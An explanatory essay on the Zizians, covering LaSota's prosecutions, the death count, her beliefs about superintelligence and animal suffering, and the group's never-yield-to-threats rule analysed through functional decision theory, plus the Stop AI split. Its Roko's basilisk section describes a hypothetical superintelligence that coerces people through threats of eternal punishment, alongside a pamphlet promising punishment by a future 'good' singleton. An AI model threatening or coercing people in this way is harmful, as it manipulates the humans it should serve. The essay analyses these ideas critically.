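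Prosecutors first brought lesser charges against Youngblut. But the Trump administration, which wanted more federal executions, signalled early on that heavier charges were coming, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. Vermont abolished the death penalty more than fifty years ago, but federal prosecutors can still seek it there. The last person sentenced to death in the state was Donald Fell, convicted in 2005, and a court later threw out the sentence because of juror misconduct, according to Vermont Public's *Man to plead guilty to Northeast Kingdom double homicide, avoiding death penalty* (2026).

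Youngblut's case then went more than a year without a hearing. At the hearing on 28 September 2026, Judge Christina Reiss complained that the two sides were exchanging evidence too slowly. She told the lawyers to agree on a schedule for pretrial motions or she would write one herself (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). She set the next hearing for 23 November.

### The cases against LaSota

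Police arrested LaSota on 16 February 2025 near Frostburg, in western Maryland. A state trooper answering a landowner's call found LaSota and two other people in tactical gear, and they wouldn't give their names. He testified that he was more suspicious of them because he had just heard about an Associated Press article on the six deaths. Maryland charged all three with trespassing and with gun and LSD offences.

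That June a federal grand jury indicted LaSota for having guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice. She has pleaded not guilty and has argued that the charge violates her constitutional right to bear arms. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

The federal case stalled in the spring of 2026, when the judge agreed to have experts assess whether LaSota was fit to stand trial. One of her lawyers had said that she couldn't follow the proceedings and that she had accused the judge of belonging to a crime ring. Ngo Comment's *Lawyers for ‘Zizians’ Trans Death Cult Leader Withdraw, Delaying Case Again* reports that her lawyers asked to withdraw in July, citing a conflict with their client. Andy Ngo, who runs the site, is openly hostile to the group and is about to publish a book about it. He presents the withdrawal as another stalling tactic, but his report quotes the lawyers as saying that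 both they and LaSota wanted to part, which is equally consistent with an ordinary disagreement.

On 12 November LaSota dropped her next lawyer too and chose to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) in The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian summary of The Banner's coverage, adds that Judge James Bredar repeatedly warned her against representing herself. LaSota told him that other prisoners had attacked and extorted her and that legal papers had gone missing. Bredar told the prosecutors to make sure her rights were respected.

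Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that LaSota's lawyer asked for her release in October, pointing out that she had spent about 20 months in detention and that the sentencing guidelines suggested 15 to 21 months for someone with no criminal record. It adds that Maryland suspended its own case against her in August and that Blank has been out on bond since February. LaSota could therefore be convicted on every current charge and still be released fairly soon, unless prosecutors somewhere decide they can tie her to a killing. Ngo acknowledges that none has charged her with one so far.

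### Six, seven or eight deaths

Most news agencies and newspapers count six deaths, which are listed in the table above. Members or associates of the group are suspected of killing four of these people: the two Zajkos, Lind and Maland. The other two, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group. Lind shot Borhanian, and a federal agent shot Bauckholt.

The higher counts, such as New Humanist's seven and Ngo's eight, probably include suicides. apdillon's newsletter *Ziz cult members appear in court*, which is as unfriendly to the group as Ngo is, lists the same six and separately describes two people around LaSota who killed themselves, one of them in 2018. The total is seven with one of these suicides and eight with both. An anonymous rationalist blamed the 2018 suicide on a sleep practice that LaSota promoted, and LaSota replied on the blog that the person had done it wrong.

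Six is a better count of the killings than eight, as long as readers are told who shot whom. The higher figure includes suicides, which matter a great deal for judging whether the group was bad for its members, but a reader who sees "eight violent deaths" will assume that somebody is suspected of eight murders.

### Warnings, and a letter to Yudkowsky

Rationalists warned one another about LaSota for years before most newspapers reported on her. The anonymous 2019 page came out three years before the first of the six deaths. A "community alert" about her followed in 2023, after the attack on Lind and the deaths of the Zajkos. Three more people had died by the time LessWrong users discussed the case again in a 2025 thread.

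The warnings probably kept some people away, though nobody can know how many. They did not stop Bauckholt, who had been to a CFAR event. She cut off her friends in the autumn of 2023, when anyone who looked up the group could have found both the page and the alert. She may never have seen them. Or she may have seen them when a warning from the rationalists already counted in LaSota's favour, since LaSota's blog had long accused the community's institutions of misconduct. An anonymous page is particularly easy to dismiss, because readers can't tell what its writer knows or has against the people it describes. Given what happened later, however, the writer may have had good reason to stay anonymous.

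In February 2025, Snyder dictated a letter of about 1,500 words by phone from jail to reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle. It was addressed to Yudkowsky, and in it Snyder said he had once been his follower but no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." Snyder has not been convicted, so Yudkowsky was assuming guilt that the trial has yet to decide. His refusal is still sensible as a general policy, because if an arrest for murder reliably got his attention, another unhappy reader might turn to violence to get it. The refusal also kept little from the public, since the reporters had the letter and could report what it said.

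## What did the Zizians believe about AI?

LaSota agreed with MIRI that a superintelligence would decide the world's future, and she used to donate to MIRI. But she wanted the superintelligence to protect every creature that can feel, and she didn't trust people who eat meat to build one that would. She later came to believe that hardly anyone has the right kind of mind to build it.

The people called Zizians have no agreed creed, so an account of their beliefs has to rely mostly on LaSota's blog, Sinceriously, which is offline but survives in copies. She sets out much of the argument in *Net Negative*, a post about a 2016 CFAR workshop on AI safety strategy, and adds later views in the comments below it. Other parts of their beliefs are known only from critics, who sometimes get them wrong.

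### What LaSota shared with MIRI

LaSota was a vegan before she heard of AI risk. She says she found LessWrong through Brian Tomasik, whom she describes as a negative utilitarian, meaning someone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. In 2012 she began reading about AI and donating to MIRI. Her main question was how to make superintelligence good for all sentient life, not just humans.

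Like MIRI, LaSota thought the outcome would depend on the goals of a singleton, a single agent that controls the world's future. Nobody could vote out or overthrow a superintelligence in that position, so any mistake its makers made in its goals might last forever. LaSota kept this view after she turned against MIRI. In a comment on her own post, she wrote that she still believed "very similar things about FAI [friendly AI] as I learned from them".

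LaSota took the stakes very literally. Lecturers at the 2016 workshop said that most people who entered the field would probably do more harm than good. She asked one of the senior people there whether that applied to her, and he or she said yes. By her account, she then offered to leave the movement for good if at least two of three judges agreed after spending a full day evaluating her. She would have moved to another city, gradually dropped her friends and stopped reading anything the community wrote, in case some influence of hers eventually reached the singleton. After several days of talks, the senior person instead decided that she would probably be fine if she took a long course in "circling", a group exercise in talking about feelings.

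This is an extreme case of taking ideas seriously. If one agent will soon control everything, and a few hundred people might affect its goals, then even one person who influences them badly could cause a disaster. Most of the others at the workshop presumably held similar beliefs and still went back to their jobs afterward.

### When she thought it would happen

*Net Negative* gives no date for superintelligence and no estimate of the chance that it kills everyone. But LaSota clearly expected to lose. In one exercise, participants took turns explaining why each of them was doomed. LaSota said that she might earn $10 million for the cause in ten years and it would still be "too little too late". Since she was thinking ten years ahead, she probably didn't expect the world to end within two, but the post gives no more specific timeline.

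LaSota also repeats a story she heard about Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder. In it, Legg warned MIRI in its early days that deep learning would soon cause an intelligence explosion, and went to work on the problem himself when MIRI wouldn't change course. The story frightened her because Legg's determination sounded like her own, and she thought he had probably made things worse. She draws no conclusion from it about when an intelligence explosion would happen.

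Her urgency came more from refusing to give up. Brent Dill, who led Black Lotus, had written that everyone was probably doomed and should take some joy in a heroic last stand. LaSota hated this. She wanted "this world to live on", and argued that she could never know that fighting was useless. In his 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky gave pessimists a similar reason to keep working, but he valued small improvements in the odds. LaSota thought nearly all the expected value of her life lay in the small chance that she would do something enormous, and she was determined to keep what she called her capacity to be extreme.

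### Why human values weren't good enough

MIRI worried that a superintelligence might not share human values. LaSota worried about that too, but she was also afraid of what would happen if it did. She called people who eat meat "flesh-eating monsters" and said they had created hell on Earth for far more "people", among whom she counted animals, than they had ever helped. It also scared her that Yudkowsky seemed to use "sentient" (able to feel) when he meant "sapient" (able to reason). A superintelligence that valued only reasoning creatures could count a future with vast numbers of suffering animals as a success.

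At the workshop, LaSota put this as a thought experiment. Suppose you woke up on a planet where everyone cared about a strange property unrelated to feeling. The inhabitants are about to build a superintelligence that will act on their considered wishes, and it will wipe out feeling creatures to make room for computations that feel nothing. You have the property, so you will be spared. Should you help? The person she was talking to said they would come to value the property a little, in return for the inhabitants coming to value what that person cared about. LaSota thought this kind of bargaining was how people's values get corrupted. She feared that if she came to think of rationalists as her own side, she would stop judging the future on behalf of animals.

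The thought experiment shows that a superintelligence could serve its makers' values faithfully and still do something terrible. This is a fair point, and people who don't care about animals can see it by imagining makers who are indifferent to some group of humans. But the thought experiment doesn't show that ordinary human values would lead to mass suffering. People farm animals mainly because they want meat, and a superintelligence could presumably make meat without animals.

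LaSota's friends knew this objection. The pamphlet they brought to their 2019 protest at CFAR's reunion, reproduced in part in *The Zizians*, rejects the idea that nobody will have a reason to prey on animals once everything is plentiful: "false. Indifference is not enough". LaSota had said much the same in 2016, but neither text explains how the suffering would come about. Perhaps people who didn't care about animals would have a superintelligence cover other planets in wilderness, where animals would suffer starvation and disease as they do in the wild on Earth. That could happen, but it is much less certain than the language about monsters and hell suggests.

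Before LaSota joined the effort to save the world, she considered whether it would be better to let the world end, so that humans could never spread this hell across the stars. She decided to save it, a choice she described as siding with the monsters. She says she was never a negative utilitarian, though she thought negative utilitarians were in some ways closer to the truth than most people.

### Ants and Jeremy Bentham

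LaSota's view of how much an animal counts compared with a human is less clear than critics say. She describes finding four ants in the bathtub when she needed a shower before work. She considered carrying them outside, but decided that being late or smelling bad would do more harm in the long run, because her work mattered to the fate of the world. She killed them and made herself imagine being crushed.

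*The Zizians* quotes part of this story as evidence that LaSota gives animals and insects about the same moral worth as humans, but leaves out the end, where she kills the ants to get to work on time. Very few people would kill four humans for that reason, and LaSota said she didn't know whether ants had feelings. The story does show that she took their possible suffering unusually seriously. Her descriptions of farm animals as people and her comparison of animals to human babies are better evidence that she values animals and humans equally, though she never says how much an animal's life is worth relative to a human's.

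The same critic says Zizians think Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, already worked out true morality. LaSota denies this, writing that she is "not a Benthamite" and had never thought that only pleasure and pain mattered. She argued that Bentham had foreseen most later moral progress, including concern for animals, and that this showed anyone could have done so with real effort.

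This is a problem for her view of AI. If moral progress is that easy to predict, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition might be safe, because people who knew more and had thought for longer might all care about animals. LaSota would probably answer that most people aren't trying to be good, so more knowledge would only make them better at getting what they already want. This is roughly her theory of the mind, described below.

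### Who should steer

In 2016 LaSota was still willing to let others judge her. She borrowed the idea from Yudkowsky's paper on extrapolated volition, which discusses a "last judge", a human who sees a prediction of the future a superintelligence is about to create and can veto it. LaSota thought the veto was itself dangerous. A person from 3,000 years ago would be a poor judge of the present, and might well reject a good future because it looked strange. But she also thought there were probably many people like her, determined, clever and wrong, and that somebody ought to check them before they did damage.

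At the same workshop she defended acting on her own judgement. Someone raised the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many well-meaning people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits will go ahead, even if nearly all the others rightly hold back. LaSota said the curse didn't really apply to her, because nobody else had both her information and her values. The reply was that it might apply to the values themselves, since among many people working out what matters, a few will reach a destructive answer and act on it. She answered that if her values really favoured destroying the world, she had better find that out and act accordingly.

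The reply seems right to me, and LaSota's answer doesn't address it. Someone who disagrees with almost everyone about morality may have seen something the others missed, as the early opponents of slavery did, but may also have made a mistake. LaSota said she preferred her own judgement to "that of chance", but the alternative was other people's judgement, and she had already dismissed most of them as monsters.

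In her later comments, she was no longer willing to be judged. She wrote that if AI risk was as important as everyone around her claimed, then she had "a monopoly on paths to victory for good in this world". She asked who else near AI risk even claimed to be purely good, and argued that anyone who didn't was admitting that they would lie for evil ends. On that reasoning, she could ignore their criticism. Most decent people would hesitate to say that they have never knowingly done wrong, so her test rules out nearly everyone whose opinion would be worth having.

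In 2016 she thought of herself as a villain and a Sith, after the evil order in *Star Wars*, because she believed society's morality was corrupt and didn't want its approval to influence her. Even then, she didn't think she was doing wrong. She later decided that the word "good" meant her own values, and refused to let meat eaters use it for theirs.

According to *The Zizians*, LaSota was especially interested in AI researchers and offered them techniques for changing their own minds, called "mental tech", that would help them build a singleton based on altruism. *Net Negative* contains no technical plan for building one. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of giving an AI any chosen goal, while LaSota wrote mostly about whether the people choosing the goal were good enough.

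### The theory of two cores

LaSota's theory of moral types begins with the "core", the part of a mind that she thought decides everything else. According to her glossary, as quoted in LessWrong's 2025 *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a core holds the values for which a person would sacrifice everything, and it "seems approximately unchanging across lifespan". In her theory, everything else about a person, such as habits, skills and stated beliefs, is "structure" that the core has built to serve those values.

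She believed that every person has two cores, one in each brain hemisphere, and that each core is a complete person with its own values and gender. She considered each core either "good" or "nongood". According to *The Zizians*, a nongood core puts its full effort only into its own survival or its children's. In a few people, the mechanism that limits effort this way is broken, so the core can work just as hard for strangers or animals. Someone with one such core is "single good", and someone with two is "double good". In her view, only double good people can be altruists with their whole minds.

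LaSota uses these terms herself. In *Net Negative* she calls Yudkowsky "single good" in passing, and a comment mentions "other double goods", so she didn't think she was the only one. The percentages, which don't add up, come from her critic.

| Good cores | Share of people in *The Zizians* | If each core has a 5% chance of being good | If exactly 5% of people are single good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90.25% | 94.93% |
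| One | 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.07% |

The critic's figures add up to 100.25%. The 0.25% for double good people is 5% times 5%, which assumes that each core has a 5% chance of being good, independently of the other. On that assumption, 9.5% of people would be single good, almost twice the figure given, because the good core could be the left or the right one, and each case has a probability of 5% times 95%. If 5% is the share of single good people, each core has about a 2.6% chance of being good, and only about 1 person in 1,500 is double good. The critic says only that LaSota "seems to believe" the two chances are independent, so the mistake may not be hers.

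If 0.25% of people were double good, there would be 20 million of them in a world of eight billion, and they would presumably be more common among vegans who have moved across the country to save the world. Yet the critic reports that LaSota considered herself double good and told almost everyone she recruited that they were single good.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread argues that this gave LaSota control over her followers. If half of a follower's mind is evil, the argument goes, any disagreement with LaSota must come from that half, and the good half has a duty to fight it. The commenter compares the evil half to original sin, with LaSota as the one person born without it. This is a critic's inference, not a former member's testimony, but it is consistent with the theory.

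LaSota's readers interpret her in different ways. According to another commenter, one sympathiser who has called herself a Zizian has written that people can simply choose to stop being evil, and said in an interview that LaSota sometimes dares her readers to do so. The commenter objects that this contradicts LaSota's post *Choices Made Long Ago*, where LaSota guesses that core values are "hardly mutable at all". She tells people there who despair of changing to embrace their true values or else disbelieve. The disagreement matters for AI because persuasion is the remedy for bad values if people can become good, but otherwise the remedy is to keep almost everyone away from the singleton.

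### What neurology says

The idea that every brain contains two people sounds less strange than it should because many popular books describe a logical left brain and a creative right brain. Studies of patients with surgically disconnected hemispheres have produced some very odd results, but they don't suggest that each hemisphere has its own fixed moral character. In a healthy brain, the two hemispheres are also in constant contact.

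Commenters in the thread raised several more specific objections. Some people report three or more personalities, but nobody has more than two hemispheres. When someone has two personalities, each can use both hands. Yet each hemisphere mainly controls the hand on the opposite side, so a personality that lived in one hemisphere should be clumsy with one hand.

The group used a sleep practice that was supposed to rest one hemisphere of the brain at a time. The version in *The Zizians* only makes sense if each eye serves a single hemisphere, but in humans each eye serves both. A little over half of the fibres in the optic nerves cross to the other side of the brain and the rest stay on their own side, so the right hemisphere receives everything to a person's left, whichever eye sees it. This is why a stroke that destroys the visual area of one hemisphere leaves a person blind to half of the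 scene in both eyes.

The sympathiser says that the anonymous critic made up that version of the practice, so LaSota may not have made this mistake. But the objections about hands and about third personalities apply to the theory itself, and LaSota's glossary makes it hard to read the theory as a metaphor.

A simpler explanation is that members created the second person by looking for it. Everyone has a story about what sort of person they are, and someone who is exhausted and expects to find two people inside can probably learn to tell it as a story about two people. The discovery then seems to confirm the theory. Much the same thing seems to have happened at Leverage Research, where people spent hours searching their minds for hidden objects and found them.

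LaSota treated the theory as an infohazard, meaning information that can harm people who learn it, and listed its terms in a separate glossary. One commenter recalls that she thought the theory contributed to the suicide of Maia Pasek, a member of her circle who had tried the sleep practice.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known infohazard in the rationalist community is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that LessWrong user Roko Mijic posted in July 2010. He imagined a superintelligence that was benevolent in most respects and wanted people to build it as soon as possible. It couldn't change the past to speed up its creation. But if people in 2010 could predict that it would punish everyone who had known it might exist and hadn't worked to create it, some of them would help out of fear. That would give the AI a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes. The threat works only on people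 who have heard of it, so reading the post supposedly made someone a target. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks it in the eye. According to MIRI's Rob Bensinger, Mijic meant the idea as an argument against building such an AI.

Yudkowsky called Mijic an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. He didn't think the argument worked, because the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone once it existed, and people in 2010 knew far too little about its reasoning for its threats to work on them. But Mijic had mentioned that the idea gave somebody nightmares, and Yudkowsky was also afraid someone might find a version that did work. The ban made the basilisk famous, and many outsiders assumed that rationalists believed in it, though few seem to have. Some pointed out that one can just as easily imagine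 a superintelligence dedicated to preventing the basilisk, so there is no reason to obey one imaginary AI over another.

LaSota was one of the people it frightened. In a passage from her blog that the New York Times quoted in 2025, she wrote that she came to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. This almost reverses Mijic's original idea, in which the AI punishes people who don't help. She told two friends and a CFAR staff member that she was suffering from basilisks, but refused to give details because she thought spreading the idea could do harm.

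She responded defiantly, writing that her commitment to doing right held even if she would "actually suffer eternally for it", and that anyone who would do evil in the depths of hell is evil. This fits her wider belief that people should never give in to threats.

*The Zizians* makes the more serious claim that LaSota overcame her fear of basilisks by trying to become one. It also says that she supports "Nuremberg Trials" after the singularity for people who have eaten meat, but that she doesn't write about this publicly. The protest pamphlet is stronger evidence because it is in the group's own words. Its answers to what would prevent an evil singleton include "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it."

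The text threatens only the people who would build hell, which in context most likely means AI researchers who would give a superintelligence ordinary human values. The protesters planned to hand it out at a gathering full of people who worked on AI risk or funded that work. The critic reads it more broadly, as a threat against everyone who is "nongood". The threat, as in Mijic's argument, is that a future superintelligence will punish readers for what they do now, but here the punisher is "Good", presumably a singleton with the right values. The text also warns readers not to feel safe just because good would destroy hell, since somebody would have to make good win first.

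Three years before the protest, someone at the workshop asked LaSota what she would want for herself after a good singularity. She described an endless meadow of clover under the stars, where she could walk without worrying about stepping on insects. She would learn how many animals she had killed before she became a vegan, and who they were, mourn them for as long as she needed, and finally let go of her anger.

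## Why did the Zizians hold that one should never give in to a threat?

The Zizians based the rule on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that people can benefit from being disposed to refuse blackmail, because a blackmailer who foresees the refusal will pick another victim. The Zizians extended this reasoning to every kind of conflict. But it works only if the other side foresees the refusal and backs off because of it, and police officers and landlords seldom do.

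*The Zizians*, a web page hostile to the group, states the rule most clearly. It says members think that anyone who surrenders has chosen a strategy that invites coercion, while someone who fights bitterly makes coercion not worth trying. It lists "nosell" and "collapse the timeline" as their phrases for this.

LaSota's own words are less absolute. In *Net Negative* she recalls warning a senior person at the 2016 workshop that she would retaliate if that person used what she had confided to push her out of the community. The retaliation she had in mind was a public accusation of prejudice against trans people. She reasoned that if the right thing to do was always to surrender, "the right thing would always lose", so deterrence was necessary. That is a good argument against always surrendering, but it doesn't rule out surrendering sometimes.

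### Newcomb's problem

The theory grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the player does now can change what is inside.

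The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already in box B or it isn't, and either way the player gets an extra $1,000 by taking box A too. The case for taking only box B is that people who do so nearly always get the million. They average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. With these prizes, taking only box B does better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

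Philosophers fall into two main camps on this. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which here means taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be most pleased to learn one had done, which means taking only box B. Causal theorists admit that they would leave with less money but answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, compares this answer to saying that a superintelligence has decided to pay people for believing the sky is green.

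Yudkowsky objects that a causal theorist who heard about the game in advance and could make an unbreakable resolution would resolve to take only box B, even though they call that choice irrational. They would do so because a resolution made early enough causes the predictor to fill the box.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky meant his timeless decision theory to give people the benefit of such a resolution without their having to make one. His blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes it as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. Under functional decision theory, a later version of the same idea, people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it.

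Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor is like the second calculator, because her model of the player's reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the player does. If the player's reasoning ends in "take only box B", her model's probably did too, in which case the box is full.

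The theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum slightly protects people with the gene, as 89% of those who chew it die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Gum-chewers still die more often overall because more of them have the gene. Giving up gum because of that overall figure would be a mistake, since whether someone has the gene doesn't depend on a prediction of what they will decide. Timeless decision theory and causal decision theory both recommend chewing the gum.

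Functional decision theory also agrees with its rivals whenever everything that varies with a person's act is an effect of that act. The theories recommend different acts mostly when somebody else is predicting what the person will do. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a person's reasoning in the way a predictor's forecast does, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Newcomb's problem specifies that there is a predictor, but in a real quarrel people have to guess whether the other side is one, and someone who already wants to fight can easily convince themselves that it is.

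### When refusing blackmail pays

In Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, a blackmailer has a secret that would ruin both her and her victim. She writes a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

Under both causal and evidential decision theory, a blackmail victim should pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A blackmailer can therefore safely target people who follow either theory. Someone who follows functional decision theory refuses to pay even after receiving a blackmail letter, so blackmailers rarely send them one.

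But the theory doesn't recommend refusing whatever the odds. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and is worth it. At 0.11% it costs $1,100, and the same theory recommends paying. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, which must be a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

Suppose people lose 10 if they give in to a threat and 100 if it is carried out. People who give in always get threats, so they lose 10. People who refuse have a probability q of being spared, because the threatener foresees the refusal and makes no threat. Otherwise they lose 100. They therefore lose 100 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 10 only if q is above 0.9.

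| Chance that a refuser is spared (q) | Average cost of refusing | Cost of giving in | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | Refuse |
| 0.95 | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | Give in |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Give in |

The required probability rises as the threat gets worse relative to the demand, and it is 99.9% in the paper's example. If someone might die for refusing a small demand, refusing makes sense only if the threatener almost never misjudges people.

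The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects even this limited advice. He refereed the paper for a journal that turned it down, and explains his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who is certain never to face anything similar again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. If Schwarz is right, the Zizian rule loses its basis, though the rule fails even if he is wrong.

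### A police stop and an eviction

A police officer who stops cars for broken tail lights does so regardless of who is driving. He has usually never heard of the driver and doesn't know how the driver makes decisions. A driver who would fight is therefore about as likely to be stopped as one who would hand over a licence, and q is close to zero. On the figures above, the driver loses 100 by fighting and 10 by complying.

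Most people who would comply rarely meet an officer, but that makes no difference. Given these losses, a policy of fighting does better only if it cuts the number of stops by more than 90%, and here it hardly cuts them. The officer is more like the gene than the predictor, so functional decision theory itself recommends handing over the licence.

Even an officer who foresaw a fight might not back off. Police who expect violence usually bring more officers, as they did at the 2019 protest. The blackmailer, by contrast, leaves refusers alone because she only wants the money, and publishing the secret would ruin her too.

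A landlord who sues over unpaid rent also follows a general rule, since he would sue most tenants who stopped paying. And he gains from carrying out his threat, because an eviction gives him his property back. If he could foresee that a tenant would fight, he would probably not rent to that tenant.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit that resembles renting more than blackmail does. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can spot a lie 99% of the time, so people who wouldn't pay mostly get left behind. Under functional decision theory, the passenger should pay, even once safely in town. A tenant who has moved in after promising to pay rent is in a similar position. Landlords are much worse than Parfit's driver at spotting lies, so the comparison is loose,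 but it suggests that the theory would more often favor paying than fighting.

### Would a reputation for fighting help?

The best argument for the Zizians' reading is that a reputation for fighting back can deter threats. A stranger can't predict what a person will do, but can find out how that person has responded before. If a group became known for never giving in, landlords and officials might decide that it wasn't worth the trouble, and one expensive fight could bring years of peace. Similarly, *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that vengeful people rarely face blackmail, but it adds that they need no new decision theory for this, because they care more about revenge than about the money.

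In the example above, however, someone who fights to build a reputation loses 90 more than someone who gives in, so the reputation has to prevent more than nine later demands to be worthwhile. The fighter also has to be alive and out of prison to benefit.

The group could also argue that its members' refusals would have more effect together than alone. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who must each decide whether to pay $1,000 to vote, and who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they know that they all reason alike, each can treat the decision as one for the whole group, and they all vote. Strikes work similarly, because many people refusing together can change a policy that no single person could. But there were never more than about a dozen Zizians, far too few to change how the police treat people who resist.

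*The Zizians* objects that the group ignored differences in power, and that people who can't do enough harm in a fight to deter their opponents will end up in jail or dead. This is right, but a deeper problem is that the same reasoning applies to the state, which also has a reputation to protect. If officers let everyone go who threatened to fight, more people would threaten to fight, so the state should never back down either. When two sides that never back down meet, they fight, and the state nearly always wins.

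Deterrence can also fail against a lone landlord, although it seems more likely to work because he can't call up reinforcements. Lind responded to an alleged threat from a tenant by arming himself.

One reply on LessWrong to the Zizians is that people already act more as these theories recommend than as causal decision theory does, without thinking very hard. On this view, anyone who believes the theories demand behaviour radically different from how people ordinarily act has usually misunderstood them. Most people would pay Parfit's driver because they had promised to. Many would refuse to be bullied by a colleague who was testing how much they would put up with, but would hand their wallet to an armed stranger. People seem to have a fair sense of when someone's behaviour towards them depends on what sort of person they are.

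The theory can just as easily support compromise. At the 2016 workshop, according to *Net Negative*, the senior person used timeless decision theory to argue that LaSota should let other people adjust her values a little. LaSota adds that at the time she didn't really believe the theory applied between humans. She already believed in deterrence, though, and the theory may have given her a reason for it.

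The lack of exceptions may have been part of the rule's appeal. *self blackmail and alternatives*, by someone who used to talk with LaSota, observes that breaking a commitment once makes it easier to break again, as with New Year's resolutions. It quotes an early post in which LaSota describes a file of commitments that would lose its power forever if she broke even one. Yudkowsky's injunctions against doing terrible things are also supposed to hold without exceptions. But someone who follows those too strictly usually just misses out on a supposed benefit, whereas the Zizian rule can get people killed if applied too strictly.

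### How far the rule explains particular acts

Brennan writes that the Zizians stabbed their landlord and got into a shootout because they believed in always escalating when threatened, and reports that they argued for this seriously and coherently long before any violence. Those arguments are good evidence that they meant it, but much weaker evidence of why a particular person committed a particular act. Brennan also calls any account of the group's inner workings speculative. One sympathiser instead attributes the group's extreme acts to radical veganism and anarchism. Most of the defendants haven't explained themselves, and some deny the acts altogether.

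The Vermont shooting most closely matches the belief that one should never give in to a threat. Prosecutors say Youngblut fired on the agents without warning, which is roughly what someone who believed in never surrendering might do. But Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and a frightened person without that belief might also shoot.

The other cases fit the rule less well. Lind's tenants faced a threat, since he had sued them, but the attack he described sounds more like an ambush than a refusal to surrender. Prosecutors say the motive for his later murder was to silence a witness, which would make sense under causal decision theory too. The prosecutor's account of the Zajko killings mentions a family quarrel but no threat. *The Zizians* suggests that the rule led the 2019 protesters to scream at the police, but says that this is speculation about their motives.

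LaSota herself seems to have backed down at times. Her blog describes a long quarrel with a housemate she accused of trying to drive her out of her home. She felt she might have to stay so that he wouldn't gain from pressuring her, but she seems to have left anyway. The authorities allege that she later faked her death to escape criminal charges.

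## Why did Stop AI break away from Pause AI?

Stop AI's founders wanted to blockade AI companies, and Pause AI wouldn't let its volunteers break the law. The groups also disagree about whether AI companies should pause or stop for good. Both believe that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and both forbid violence. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders, allegedly hit a fellow member and gave up on nonviolence. He then disappeared.

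### How much the groups owe to the rationalists

Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Pause AI took its name from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Meindertsma founded the group two months later, and the institute is now its largest single funder. Pause AI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, Pause AI US, from Berkeley. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank, a typical effective altruist career.

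The founders of Stop AI had less typical backgrounds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of both groups, describes them in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Kirchner had been an electrical technician in Seattle and then a delivery driver, and lived in a homeless shelter for four months after moving to San Francisco. Guido Reichstadter had worked as a jeweller for twenty years. He had also campaigned on climate change and abortion rights, and in 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Another leading member, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and other causes.

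Stop AI borrowed the rationalists' account of the danger. Its website warned of "recursive self-improvement", the feedback loop in MIRI's argument, and in October 2024 someone explained on LessWrong why the group was barricading OpenAI. But the post named the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion as its inspiration. Stop AI was also small and poor. At one point it had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, and it had none of the large donors who pay for much of the work on AI risk. It was on bad terms with some prominent rationalists. Its account called Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer".

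So "splinter group" fits Stop AI only loosely, since many of its methods and some of its leading members came from other protest movements.

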